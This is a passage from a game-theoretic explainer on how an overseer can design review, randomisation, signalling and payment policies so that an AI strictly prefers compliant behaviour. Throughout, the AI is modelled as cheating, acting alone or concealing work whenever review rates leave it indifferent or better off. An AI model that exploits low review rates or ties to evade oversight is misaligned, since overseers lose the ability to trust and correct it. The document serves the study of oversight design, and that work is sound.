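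In larger trees, the overseer can test all end points together. In *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) first compute the punishment values from the bottom of the tree up. They then work down from the root and record each node's *capacity*, which is the highest punishment value among the branches the AI has passed up on the way there. An end point is feasible if it gives the AI at least that end point's capacity. By the strict test, it is secure against any tie if it gives the AI more than that.

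### Randomised policies

If the overseer randomises, the result is a probability distribution over end points. Chen and colleagues assume that the AI doesn't randomise, since it always has a deterministic best response. A distribution p can then arise only if the AI takes a single branch at every AI node that the game reaches with positive probability.

Both tests extend to such distributions by the same reasoning. Let u_A(p | v) be the AI's expected payoff from p once the game has reached v. The distribution is feasible if and only if, at every AI node v reached with positive probability,

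u_A(p | v) ≥ M(w) for every other branch w at v,

and the overseer can bring it about however the AI settles ties if and only if all these inequalities are strict. To prove the second part, start with the last AI nodes on the path and work backwards. At each of them, staying on the path is worth u_A(p | v) to the AI, and leaving it is worth at most M(w). The AI therefore has only one optimal choice there, which fixes what staying on the path is worth at the nodes before. Conversely, if M(w) is at least u_A(p | v) at some node that the game can reach, the AI can switch to w there without loss and change the outcome.

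The inequalities have to hold at each node, not just on average, because an AI that can see the result of the overseer's random choice will compare its options from that point. The overseer can't use a more generous path that another draw would have produced to keep the AI on an unattractive one.

In the original example, if the overseer rechecks reports with probability r, the AI gets 2 − r from reporting and the overseer gets 4 + 2r. The strict test requires 2 − r > 1, so r must be below 1, and the overseer can secure any payoff below 6, compared with 4 without randomising. Chen and colleagues give an example in which randomising raises the leader's payoff from 2 to 2.8. The follower is indifferent at the optimum there too.

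### Do ties still depend on coincidence?

For single-move games, the defence of favourable ties was that L and H agree for almost all payoffs. Bulinski and colleagues state this for payoff matrices whose entries can all vary independently. A tree can be written as a matrix with a row for each overseer policy and a column for each AI plan, but its entries are not independent. In the original example, the overseer has four pure policies and the AI has two plans, so the matrix has eight cells. The tree has only four end points, so each appears in two cells. Filling the eight cells at random would almost never produce a matrix that could come from a tree, so a result about almost all matrices doesn't cover trees.

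Trees also contain ties that no change in the payoffs can remove. Suppose that after a recheck, the AI can correct the problems the overseer found or dispute them. Correcting gives the payoffs listed above for a recheck, and disputing gives the AI only 0.5. The plans "act alone, and correct if rechecked" and "act alone, and dispute if rechecked" are equivalent for every choice of payoffs, because an AI that acts alone never faces a recheck.

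The plan "report, and dispute if rechecked" gives the AI the same payoff as "report, and correct if rechecked" if the overseer approves every report, and a lower payoff otherwise. Its margin in the linear program is therefore exactly zero, and it stays zero if all payoffs change slightly. The argument from random payoffs assumes that a zero margin occurs only by coincidence, so it fails for trees as it stands.

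These ties are harmless because the tied plans lead to the same end points and give the overseer the same payoff. A tie can matter only when the AI is indifferent between different outcomes. As derived below, in a tree without chance events or hidden moves, L equals H whenever no two end points give the AI the same payoff.

1. Take the overseer's best outcome under favourable ties. If the AI is indifferent at some node between staying on the path and moving to another node w, choose a node where this happens with no such tie further along.
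2. The punishment value M(w) is the AI's payoff at one particular end point beyond w. Staying on the path has the same expected value for the AI.
3. If the rest of the path led to a single end point, two end points would give the AI the same payoff, which the assumption rules out. So the overseer randomises somewhere further along.
4. At some node there, the overseer randomises between branches that are worth different amounts to the AI. Otherwise all the end points it reaches would give the AI the same payoff.
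5. The overseer can shift a tiny amount of probability towards the branch that is better for the AI. The AI now strictly prefers to stay on the path at the tied node, and the path becomes slightly more attractive at every earlier AI node as well.
6. Repeating this for any remaining ties makes every inequality strict. The shifts can be as small as the overseer likes, so its payoff stays as close to H as it likes.

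Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range are almost never equal, so the conclusion for single-move games also holds for these trees, though for a different reason. It still holds with chance events, because each pair of deterministic plans gives the AI an average of end-point payoffs, and averages of random payoffs over separate parts of the tree are almost never equal. With hidden moves, the proof fails at the fifth step, because an overseer that can't tell two nodes apart has to use the same probabilities at both, and a shift that breaks a tie at one may do harm at the other.

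The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The original example violates it, since a recheck and a rollback both give the AI 1, but the overseer can still break the tie by approving some reports. If the overseer had to recheck every report, it couldn't make reporting more attractive. H would still be 6, but L would be 0, because any policy less severe than always rolling back would make the AI strictly prefer to act alone. In that case, a rollback worth 0.99 to the AI would let the overseer secure 6, and one worth 1.01 would leave it with 0. With approval available, the same two values would give it 6 and 5.98.

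An overseer can therefore protect itself against ties by keeping some way to reward the behaviour it wants. Threats alone may not be enough once they are as severe as possible. Ties are likely if the AI cares only about reaching a pass mark, as in satisfaction games.

### Computing the best policy

The overseer could in principle list all policies and plans and treat the tree as a single-move game, but the list grows exponentially with the tree. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, presents faster methods that he developed with Conitzer in 2010. For pure policies, the algorithm starts at the end points and works back, recording which end points the overseer can reach from each node. At an overseer node, it combines the sets from all branches. At an AI node, it discards any end point that gives the AI less than it could secure in another branch. The overseer then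 picks its favourite of the end points that remain at the root, and a second pass down the tree fills in the policy, including the punishments. The running time grows at most in proportion to n × m, where n is the number of nodes and m is the number of end points.

For randomised policies, the algorithm tracks the combinations of payoffs the overseer can bring about. After a report in the original example, these form a line from (2, 4) to (1, 6), with the AI's payoff first. At the AI's node, the algorithm discards the part of the line where the AI gets less than it would from its other branch. If a rollback leaves the AI with 1, the whole line remains and the overseer can get 6. If a rollback leaves it with 1.5, only the half where the AI gets at least 1.5 remains, and the overseer can get at most 5. The overseer never needs to mix more than two branches at a node, so the problem stays manageable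 in trees with two players.

These methods work only under fairly strict conditions. The next table summarises them, using results from Letchford and from Bošanský and colleagues. "Fast" means that the running time grows polynomially with the size of the game.

| Type of game | Best pure policy | Best randomised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, two players, no chance, all moves visible | Fast | Fast |
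| The same, with three or more players | Fast | NP-hard |
| The same, with two players, but different paths can lead to the same node | Fast | NP-hard |
| Tree with chance events | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Game with hidden information | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The third row applies if the overseer must respond to a situation the same way regardless of what led to it. In a tree, the overseer's response can depend on the history, which makes the problem easier.

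Chance events make the problem hard because they tie separate parts of the tree together. An AI that doesn't yet know which branch chance will select compares averages over all of them. The overseer then has to choose the branches in which to treat the AI generously, so that the average is high enough while giving up as little as possible itself. This resembles the *knapsack problem* of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, from which Letchford and Conitzer derived their hardness proof. Bošanský and colleagues give a method that comes as close to the optimum as the overseer likes in trees with chance events, and its running time grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. They leave open whether such a method exists for games in which the players sometimes move simultaneously, where finding the best randomised policy is NP-hard even without chance events.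 Both problems become fast to solve if the overseer can send recommendations to the AI.

An overseer may also be able to commit at only some of its nodes, or each commitment may reduce its payoff. Letchford shows that the best pure policy can still be computed quickly in a tree without chance events or hidden information, though the running time grows by a further factor of m. He leaves open whether the same is true of randomised policies with two players.

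Letchford assumes throughout that the AI settles ties in the overseer's favour. Dropping this assumption doesn't make the hard cases easier. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment*, Farina, Marchesi and colleagues convert logical formulas into games with hidden information. Whatever the rule for ties, the overseer's payoff in every Stackelberg equilibrium is 1 if some assignment of "true" and "false" satisfies the formula, and less than 1 if none does. Telling these two cases apart is therefore NP-hard. But in trees without chance events or hidden moves, if the AI's payoff is different at every end point, the overseer can compute H with the fast algorithm, and L equals H.

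### Mistakes off the expected path

A Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that nobody makes a mistake, so the overseer's policy may include poor choices at nodes that the players don't expect to reach. In an example from Farina and colleagues, the overseer can end the game with 5 for each player or hand over to the AI. The AI can then end the game with 10 for the overseer and 1 for itself, or hand back. If it hands back, it gets 0 and the overseer chooses whether to get 0 or 1. The overseer expects the AI to end the game and get 1, so a policy that chooses 0 at the last node does just as well in equilibrium as one that chooses 1. But if the AI hands back by mistake, the overseer gets 0 when it could have had 1.

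To exclude such policies, game theorists assume that players "tremble", meaning that each player takes every available action with at least some tiny probability. The solution is whatever equilibrium play approaches as this probability shrinks to zero. Play then occasionally reaches every node, so it matters what the overseer would do there. In one version, *extensive-form perfection*, players allow for both their own future mistakes and the other player's, while in another, *quasi-perfection*, they allow only for the other player's.

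Trembles can also settle ties, sometimes against the overseer. In another of Farina and colleagues' examples, the AI can end the game with 1 for each player or let the overseer choose between two end points. One gives the overseer 10 and the AI 1, and the other gives both players 0. In the strong equilibrium, the overseer commits to the first end point. The AI then gets 1 either way and settles the tie by letting the overseer choose, so the overseer gets 10. If the overseer has any chance of choosing the wrong end point by mistake, the AI expects less than 1 from letting it choose, so it ends the game at once and the overseer gets 1. The solution with trembles therefore doesn't approach the strong equilibrium as the chance of a mistake shrinks. The overseer gets only the guaranteed value, because no policy makes letting it choose worth more than 1 to the AI.

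The original example is much more robust to such mistakes. If the overseer fails to roll back one unreported change in a hundred, the AI's expected payoff from acting alone is 1.03. The overseer can make up for this by approving slightly more than 3% of reports, and its payoff falls only from 6 to about 5.94.

Trembles can also overturn the pessimistic prediction. In a third example, the AI can end the game with 1 for each player or continue and choose again, this time between 1 and 0 for itself, with the overseer getting 0 either way. If the AI settles ties against the overseer, it continues and gets 1, leaving the overseer with 0. If it allows for a slip at its second choice, it prefers to stop, and the overseer gets 1. An AI that assumes it won't make mistakes itself remains indifferent, so quasi-perfection doesn't overturn the prediction here.

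Farina and colleagues conclude that neither the strong nor the weak equilibrium is a suitable basis for refinement by trembles. They instead use the set of all Stackelberg equilibria, under any tie-breaking rule, and prove that solutions with trembles always approach a member of this set. A policy and a best response to it belong to the set exactly when no other policy guarantees the overseer more than it gets from that pair. The overseer's payoff after refinement therefore lies between L and H. When L and H are equal, trembles can improve what the overseer does at unexpected nodes but can't change its payoff in the limit.

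*Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Marchesi, Farina and colleagues, 2018), by the same group, defines the quasi-perfect version directly. The AI has to choose optimally at each of its nodes, allowing for later mistakes by the overseer, and the overseer's commitment has to be optimal at each of the overseer's nodes, allowing for later mistakes by the AI. The paper proves that every such solution is also a Stackelberg equilibrium. To compute one, it gives sequences of actions minimum probabilities that shrink faster for longer sequences. Without this condition, the method can go wrong, and in one example it would have the overseer take a clearly inferior action a third of the time. The paper's algorithm found approximate solutions in games with thousands of nodes, but no known algorithm computes the exact limit.

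Marchesi and colleagues' definition requires optimal choices at unexpected nodes, but it still allows threats that the overseer would rather not carry out, because the AI adjusts to any change in the commitment. In the variant where a rollback damages the system and gives the overseer −6, leaving an unreported change in place would give the overseer one point more than rolling it back whenever the AI acted alone by mistake. But if the overseer committed to leaving such changes in place, the AI would also start to act alone on purpose unless the overseer approved more reports.

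If the overseer rolls back unreported changes with probability q, the AI's expected payoff from acting alone is 4 − 3q. To keep the AI reporting, the overseer can recheck reports with probability at most 3q − 2, and rechecking at that maximum gives the overseer an expected payoff of 6q per report. If the AI acts alone by mistake with probability μ, raising q increases the overseer's payoff from reports at a rate of 6(1 − μ) and lowers its payoff from rollbacks at a rate of μ. Rolling back every unreported change is therefore best unless μ exceeds 6/7. An overseer that approves every report can roll back fewer unreported changes, since the AI then strictly prefers to report as long as q exceeds 2/3.

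## Can the overseer force a chosen mix of behaviours?

An overseer may want an AI to mix several behaviours in set proportions. Suppose an AI can do each task by either of two acceptable methods, A or B. The overseer wants A in 60% of tasks and B in 40%, perhaps to compare the methods, or so that a hidden flaw in one of them can't spoil all the work. Reviews lower the AI's payoff, which for each method is 1 minus the rate at which the overseer reviews work that uses it.

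An overseer that cares only about its expected payoff wouldn't aim for a particular mix of behaviours in this game. If the AI is indifferent between two actions, the overseer's payoff from any mix of them is a weighted average of its payoffs from each, so one of the two actions alone is at least as good. The overseer needs the mix only if it values the proportions themselves, or if the proportions influence what somebody else does.

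### Why one fixed policy isn't enough

If the overseer reviews both methods at a rate of 15%, the AI gets 0.85 from either. Using A in 60% of tasks is then a best response, but so is using A always or never. If the overseer lowers the rate for A to 14.9%, the AI uses A every time instead of mixing, whereas in the inspection game a change of this size secured almost exactly what the overseer wanted.

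The same problem arises in every game in this model. The AI randomises only between actions that tie, so no policy makes a mix its only best response. A small change of policy either keeps the tie, which leaves the proportions up to the AI, or breaks it, which leads the AI to drop at least one of the actions.

The overseer can't approximate the mix either, although it could approximate the payoff H. Against any policy, the AI has a best response without randomising. Suppose the target outcome reaches an AI node v with probability p(v), and the AI's most common branch there has probability s. If the AI always takes a single branch at v instead, the outcome differs from the target by a probability of at least p(v)(1 − s). In the example, p(v) is 1 and s is 0.6, so the AI uses the wrong method in at least 40% of tasks. The overseer can therefore force a 60/40 split only in the most generous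 sense, which relies on the AI to break the tie in exactly those proportions.

This gives a firmer reason for the condition introduced earlier for game trees, that the AI takes only one branch at every AI node the game reaches. Chen and colleagues call distributions that meet this condition *realisable*, but they derive it by assuming that the AI never randomises. Without that assumption, the AI could also produce other distributions, but only at a tie, and the overseer couldn't rely on any of them. The condition therefore limits what the overseer can secure even if the AI can randomise. To secure a realisable distribution, the overseer must still make the AI strictly prefer the required branch at every AI node the game reaches.

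### Announcing a draw

The condition restricts only the AI's moves, so the overseer can do the randomising itself. It prepares two policies, draws one at random before each task and tells the AI which.

| Probability of the draw | Review rate for A | Review rate for B | AI's payoff from A | AI's payoff from B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | A |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |

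The AI strictly prefers A after one announcement and B after the other, so the overseer gets its 60/40 split no matter how the AI breaks ties. The game now starts with a random move by the overseer, which leads to one of two nodes where the AI moves, and the AI takes a single branch at each.

The AI has to learn the result of the draw before it chooses. If it knows only the probabilities, it works with the average review rates, which are 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14% for A and 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16% for B. Method A is then worth 0.86 and method B 0.84, so the AI always picks A.

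In the inspection game, the overseer's coin toss decided whether a review took place, so an AI that saw it could cheat whenever there would be no review. The draw in this example decides only between two sets of review rates, so the AI can see it and still not know whether the overseer will review the task at hand. By Conitzer's earlier point, a draw that the AI can see doesn't raise the overseer's expected payoff. It lets the overseer control the proportions of behaviours, though this may lower that payoff.

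The overseer can change the proportions just by changing the probabilities of the draw. In the example, both announcements are worth 0.9 to the AI. If one were worth more, an AI that could delay or resubmit a task might wait for it, and the split would shift. An overseer that needs exactly 60% in every batch, not just on average, can replace the draw with a schedule that favours A in three of every five tasks.

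### Recommending an action

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, study a general form of this method. The overseer chooses a probability p(i, a) for each pair of an overseer action i and an AI action a. It draws a pair, recommends a to the AI and plays i itself. The AI hears the recommendation but doesn't see i. From the recommendation it can work out how likely each overseer action now is, namely p(i, a) divided by the total probability of all pairs that contain a. The AI has no reason to disobey if, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′,

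Σ_i p(i, a) u_A(i, a) ≥ Σ_i p(i, a) u_A(i, a′).

These constraints allow ties, so an overseer that doesn't want to depend on ties needs every inequality to be strict. In a single-move game where the overseer can commit to any policy, it can then secure a mix of AI actions if and only if every action in the mix is inducible. To do this, it pairs each recommendation with a policy that induces the recommended action. If no such policy exists, a recommendation can't make the AI strictly prefer the action either, because recommendations only change what the AI believes about the overseer's move. The earlier mixing argument applies to each recommendation separately, so if the AI obeys the recommendations only at a tie, the overseer can break the ties by shifting each accompanying policy slightly and keep nearly the same payoff.

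Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that in a single-move game with one follower, recommendations never raise the leader's best payoff. Each recommended action is a best response to the policy that comes with it, so the leader can always use the most profitable pair of policy and action.

With two or more followers, the proportions of the mix can matter, because one follower's behaviour affects another's. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge wants a lion to come out to one of two open places. The lion avoids people and can always hide, and a photographer will leave home only if the chance of finding the lion is good enough. The manager tosses a coin to decide which place to go to herself, directs the lion to the other and tells the photographer to stay at home. If the lion went to one place more often, the photographer would go there.

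This solution depends on two ties. The photographer gets 1 by staying at home and expects 2 × ½ = 1 from either open place. The lion gets 1 whether it hides or comes into the open and avoids people. Hiding gives the lion its highest possible payoff, so no change to the manager's policy can make it strictly prefer to come out.

### Making scarce reviews go further

Announcements can raise the overseer's payoff even with one AI if the overseer can't set its review rate freely. Hernández and Neeman (2022), in *How Bayesian Persuasion Can Help Reduce Illegal Parking*, consider a driver who parks illegally if the chance of a sanction is below one third. The city has only enough inspectors to make that chance one quarter, so without announcements the driver always parks illegally. If the city tells the driver whether an inspector is nearby, it deters the driver a quarter of the time.

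The city can do better by telling them less. It announces a high risk whenever an inspector is nearby, and also in two thirds of the cases in which there is none. In the remaining cases it announces that the risk is "as usual", and drivers who understand the policy know that this means no risk at all. A driver who hears "high" faces a chance of

(1/4) / (1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3) = 1/3

and doesn't park. The city makes this announcement three quarters of the time, so it deters three quarters of the violations with the same inspectors.

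At this optimum the driver is exactly at the threshold, but the city can break the tie with a small adjustment. If it announces a high risk in 65% rather than two thirds of the cases without an inspector, the chance of a sanction after that message rises to about 34%, and the city deters the driver nearly 74% of the time. A lower target leaves a wider margin above the threshold. To deter the driver in exactly 60% of cases, the city can announce a high risk in 60% of cases, including all those with an inspector nearby, and the chance of a sanction after that message is then about 42%. The city can secure any share below three quarters with strict incentives.

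An overseer that can review only a quarter of an AI's tasks could use the same method. It would mark just under three quarters of the tasks as high-risk and review about a third of those and none of the others. The AI would comply on the marked tasks and cheat on the rest. Hernández and Neeman describe the "as usual" message as a moratorium on enforcement. They mention that residents of Tel Aviv believe the city doesn't enforce parking rules from Friday evening to Saturday evening.

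### Signals in the middle of a task

In a game tree, signals can help an overseer that has only one AI and can choose any policy. Bošanský and colleagues give an example in which signals raise the leader's payoff from 1 to 1.5. The tree below has the same structure and results. An AI first decides whether to take on a task. If it does, it chooses between two methods, Left and Right, and the overseer then responds strictly or leniently.

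| AI's moves | Overseer's response | Overseer's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines the task | None | 0 | 2 |
| Takes it, chooses Left | Strict | 4 | 0 |
| Takes it, chooses Left | Lenient | 0 | 2 |
| Takes it, chooses Right | Strict | 0 | 1 |
| Takes it, chooses Right | Lenient | 1 | 3 |

Without signals, the AI takes the task only if it expects to get at least 2. It gets that much from Left only if the overseer is always lenient, which gives the overseer 0. The overseer therefore does best by being lenient after Right and strict after Left. The AI then chooses Right and gets 3, and the overseer gets 1.

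With signals, the overseer waits until the AI has taken the task and then tosses a coin to decide which method to recommend.

- If it recommends Left, it responds leniently half the time when the AI obeys, and strictly when the AI chooses Right instead. Obeying gives the overseer 2 and the AI 1.
- If it recommends Right, it responds leniently when the AI obeys and strictly when the AI chooses Left. Obeying gives the overseer 1 and the AI 3.

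On average the overseer gets 1.5 and the AI gets 2. The AI strictly prefers to obey a recommendation of Right, since Left would give it 0. But it is indifferent after a recommendation of Left, because either method gives it 1. It is indifferent at the start too, because declining would also give it 2.

The overseer can remove both ties by being lenient 51% of the time when the AI obeys a recommendation of Left. The AI then gets 1.02 from obeying and 1 from disobeying, so it strictly prefers to obey. Taking the task gives it (1.02 + 3)/2 = 2.01, so it strictly prefers that too. The overseer gets (1.96 + 1)/2 = 1.48, and the AI divides its work equally between Left and Right.

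The adjustment works because the overseer can treat the AI more generously after Left. Suppose Left instead always gave the overseer 2 and the AI 1. Right gives the AI at least 1 however strict the overseer is, so the overseer could never make the AI strictly prefer Left. It could get 1.5 if the AI broke ties in the overseer's favour, but could guarantee itself only 1.

Conitzer and Korzhyk's result about single-move games doesn't apply, because the AI makes its first decision based on its average payoff across the two recommendations. If the overseer always recommended Left, which is more profitable for the overseer, the AI would expect a payoff of only 1 and decline the task. The AI would also decline if it heard the recommendation to play Left before deciding whether to take the task, so the overseer has to give its recommendation after the AI can no longer decline.

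Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues use signals to make computation easier in *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*. They show that the best commitment with signals can be computed in polynomial time in games with hidden information but no chance events, where finding the best ordinary commitment is NP-hard. Ordinary commitment is the special case in which the AI can receive only one recommendation at each point where it acts, so the overseer's payoff with signals is an upper limit on its payoff without them. Their algorithm for finding the best ordinary commitment starts from the solution with signals and adds restrictions until no conflicting recommendations remain. It was several orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method, so even an overseer that can't send signals may benefit from first solving the game as if it could.

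### Can the AI trust the signals?

An overseer that sends signals can also break its word by sending false ones. The city in the parking example could deter more drivers today by announcing a high risk everywhere. Hernández and Neeman assume that it won't, because drivers would eventually find out and stop believing the message. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) makes the check explicit with a trusted mediator, which tells each player what to do and, after each round, publishes the instruction it gave the leader. Anyone can then compare that instruction with what the leader visibly did. An overseer could do something similar by publishing its draws and a record of its reviews after the AI has finished.

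Such checks can't verify the parts of a policy that outsiders can't observe. Conitzer assumes that the leader can build a reputation only for what others can see, and that it will do whatever suits it best where they can't. In the following example, the AI can observe how often the overseer uses measure 1 or measure 2, but not which variant it uses.

| | AI: Left | AI: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Measure 1, variant a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
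| **Measure 1, variant b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Measure 2, variant a** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Measure 2, variant b** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the overseer could commit to everything, it would mix the two variants of measure 1 equally and get 6.5 if ties break in its favour. When variants are hidden, a promise to use variant b of measure 1 isn't credible, because variant a is better for the overseer whatever the AI does. Without signals, the best remaining outcome gives the overseer 3.5. In it, the overseer uses variant a of measure 1 half the time and variant b of measure 2 half the time, while the AI plays Left and Right equally often.

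This outcome needs the AI to randomise in the right proportions. If the AI played Left more than half the time, the overseer would secretly switch to variant a of measure 2, and the AI would then do better to play Right. If the AI always played Right, the overseer would get 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gets without any commitment. The usual adjustment, using measure 2 slightly more often, makes matters worse. Left would become the AI's only best response to the promised variants, but the overseer would then no longer want to keep its promise. An overseer that can secretly choose the variant may therefore depend on a mix of AI behaviours that it cannot enforce.

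### Paying for the behaviour

The overseer could also leave its reviews alone and reward the AI directly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, let the leader commit both to a policy and to payments that depend on what happens. If the leader plays a fixed action i and wants the follower to choose a, it has to pay

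max over a′ of u_A(i, a′) − u_A(i, a),

which is the most the follower could gain by choosing something else. If a is already tied for best, this amount is zero, and any payment above zero breaks the tie.

Payments can also make the AI strictly prefer an action that no policy could induce alone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with the following game:

| | AI: Left | AI: Middle | AI: Right |
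|---|---|---|---|
| **Overseer: Top** | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| **Overseer: Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

The overseer wants the AI to choose Left, but Right is at least as good for the AI against both of the overseer's actions. If the overseer pays the AI 1 when they play Bottom and Left, Left becomes as good as Right. The AI would still prefer Middle if the overseer always played Bottom, so the overseer plays Top a third of the time. All three actions then give the AI 2/3, and if it chooses Left, the overseer gets 1/3 after the payment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that the overseer can pay slightly more so that the AI strictly prefers Left. With a payment of 1.03, the AI gets about 0.69 from Left and the overseer gets about 0.31. The overseer needs both the payment and the mixed policy to get a positive payoff in this game.

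But a constant bonus doesn't produce a mix. If the overseer reviews methods A and B equally often and adds 0.01 to the AI's payoff for B, the AI always uses B. To get the 60/40 split, the overseer has to draw the bonus for each task, as it drew the review rates, and announce the result. It offers the bonus for A in 60% of tasks and for B in the others.

The overseer could also promise a bonus if exactly six of the next ten tasks use A. At equal review rates, every best response then uses A on six tasks and B on four. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility result because the AI can meet the quota without randomising. But the AI is still indifferent about which six tasks to use A on, and it might choose those where A suits the overseer least. An announced draw lets the overseer decide which method to use for each task.

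All these payments require the overseer to find out which method the AI used. The AI must also value the payment and expect the overseer to make it.

### A population of AIs

An overseer that deals with many different AIs may get a mix without any announcements. Suppose each AI has its own leaning t towards method A, which adds t to its payoff from A and may be negative. With review rates r_A and r_B, an AI chooses A if

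1 − r_A + t > 1 − r_B, or t > r_A − r_B.

If the leanings are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the overseer can review A at 14% and B at 16%. The 60% of AIs with a leaning above −0.02 then choose A. These are the same average rates that made an AI without a leaning choose A every time. Each AI has a strict preference, except for the negligible share whose leaning is exactly −0.02.

This is the idea behind *purification*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1973. He wanted to explain why players in a mixed equilibrium would randomise in exactly the required proportions when they are indifferent between their actions. He proposed that each player's payoffs contain small disturbances that only that player can see. Each player then almost always has one best action, but its choice looks random to the others. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite single-move games, every equilibrium mix is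 the limit of such deterministic behaviour as the disturbances shrink. In those equilibria, the proportions keep the other player indifferent. An overseer that commits can instead pick the proportions it wants by choosing the review rates, as long as it knows how the leanings are distributed.

The less the AIs differ, the more exact that knowledge has to be. If their leanings lie between −0.1 and 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the difference between the review rates changes the share that uses A by five percentage points. If they lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the same error changes the share by up to fifty points, and review rates of 14% and 16% would make every AI choose A. Purification holds for any amount of variation above zero, but an overseer with imperfect information about nearly identical AIs has little control over the split.

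The leanings must also vary independently from one AI to the next. If the overseer runs a hundred copies of one system with the same leaning, they all choose the same method, and 60% is then the probability that the whole group uses A. Hernández and Neeman note that their analysis is the same whether the city faces many drivers with different thresholds or one driver whose threshold it doesn't know. That equivalence holds for a city that wants to maximise expected deterrence, but an overseer that wants both methods in use needs AIs whose leanings actually differ.

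Hernández and Neeman also combine a varied population with announcements. Let F(r) be the share of drivers whom a sanction probability of r deters, and let μ be the average probability that the city can afford. Without messages, the city deters a share F(μ). With two messages that lead drivers to expect probabilities r_L and r_H, and which the city sends with probabilities p_L and p_H, it deters

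p_L F(r_L) + p_H F(r_H), where p_L r_L + p_H r_H = μ.

Suppose half of a group of AIs comply if the review rate is at least 10%, the other half comply only if it is at least 40%, and the overseer can review 25% of all tasks. A uniform rate of 25% makes half of the AIs comply. If the overseer instead announces a rate of 10% for half the tasks and 40% for the rest, it gets 75% compliance, provided that AIs comply when the rate exactly equals their threshold. Without that assumption, it can still guarantee almost 75% by raising both rates slightly and assigning slightly fewer tasks to the higher rate.

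Messages can help in this way only if F isn't concave, meaning that extra enforcement doesn't always bring diminishing returns. Hernández and Neeman find little evidence on this. They cite a 1974 experiment in Kansas City in which doubling police patrols had almost no statistically significant effect on street crime. A later experiment in Minneapolis doubled patrols only in small "hot spots" and reduced total crime there by 6% to 13%. They conclude that F may well be S-shaped or convex, so that small increases in enforcement achieve little until enforcement reaches a certain level. If so, an overseer might raise its review rates noticeably and see hardly any change in the proportions, then raise them slightly more and see a large change. The experiments concerned people and measured crime rather than individual thresholds, so they are weak evidence about the shape of F for AI systems.

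Harsanyi's result doesn't automatically carry over to game trees, because they have built-in ties. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) therefore disturb each player's payoff at every end point, drawing the disturbances independently from a continuous distribution. They use this to ask what players should infer when the game reaches a node that had zero probability in equilibrium. If an overseer has a fixed policy, these disturbances mean that an individual AI is almost never indifferent between plans that lead to different outcomes. The overseer still has to know the distribution of the disturbances to predict how many AIs will take each branch.

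### Why equivalent actions stay out of reach

None of these methods gives the AI a reason to choose one equivalent action over another unless it changes the AI's payoffs. After any announcement or recommendation, the AI still faces one of the overseer's available policies or a mixture of them, and equivalent actions tie under all of them. In the earlier example, telling the AI which checks to expect gives it no reason to write readable code rather than unreadable code.

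In a population of AIs, each AI's private leaning does settle whether it writes readable or unreadable code. But the share of AIs that lean towards readable code is the same under every review policy, so the overseer can't use review rates to influence the choice. A bonus for readable code would influence it, since the two versions would then be worth different amounts to the AI. But to award the bonus correctly, the overseer needs a check that can tell the two versions apart.

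## How much margin is needed if the AI only nearly best-responds?

The methods for breaking ties all assume that the AI acts on a strict preference, however slight. At a review rate of 10.1% in the inspection game, cheating lowers the AI's expected payoff by only 0.01, but it lowers the overseer's by about 9.5. An AI that makes small mistakes could cheat by accident at that review rate. An AI that believes the review rate is 9.9% would cheat on purpose, and one that ignores losses of 0.01 might too. To guard against such AIs, the overseer has to review more often than it would for a perfect best-responder, and decide how much more.

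### Why the best randomised policy is fragile

An optimal policy is *unstable* if one of the AI's best responses to it gives the overseer less than the favourable best response does, and *stable* otherwise. Suppose the AI's payoffs are fixed and the overseer's are drawn at random from a continuous range. Bulinski and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the overseer then has exactly one optimal policy, which is either pure or both randomised and unstable.

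If the AI's payoffs are also drawn at random, a pure optimal policy is stable, because two of the AI's actions almost never give it the same payoff against a single overseer action. If the AI's payoffs aren't random, a pure policy can be unstable too. In the disclosure game, for example, the overseer's best policy is to do a full review every time, but the AI then gets 0 whether it discloses or conceals.

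The proof builds on the regions of policies to which each AI action is a best response.

1. The shape of these regions depends only on the AI's payoffs. Their corners therefore form a finite list that is already fixed when someone draws the overseer's payoffs.
2. The overseer's best payoff occurs at a corner. Two corners almost never give it exactly the same payoff, so it has a single optimal policy.
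3. If this policy is randomised, at least two of the AI's actions tie there, as at any corner where the overseer mixes its own actions.
4. The overseer's payoffs from the tied actions come from different columns of the payoff table, which the draw fills independently. They are almost never equal, so one of the tied actions is worse for the overseer.

Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the *gap*, the difference between the overseer's payoffs from the best and worst tied responses, is small. If the overseer's payoffs in the table are uniform between −W and W, the probability that the optimal policy is randomised and has a gap of at most g is at most a constant times g/W. The constant depends only on how many actions each player has. If both have two actions and the AI is indifferent at only one randomised policy, the proof gives a constant of 2, so the optimal policy is randomised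 with a gap below 1% of W at most 2% of the time. The constant can be much larger in bigger games, since the proof adds up the probabilities for all corners and all pairs of actions. The bound doesn't mean that most optimal policies have a large gap, because many of them may be pure.

This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result that H and L are equal for almost all payoffs, because L measures what the overseer can approach with policies near the tie, while instability describes what can happen at the tie. In the inspection game, L and H are equal, but the gap at a review rate of 10% is 9.5. Bulinski and colleagues warn that if the overseer's policy is too close to a tie, an AI willing to give up only a little of its own payoff can greatly harm the overseer.

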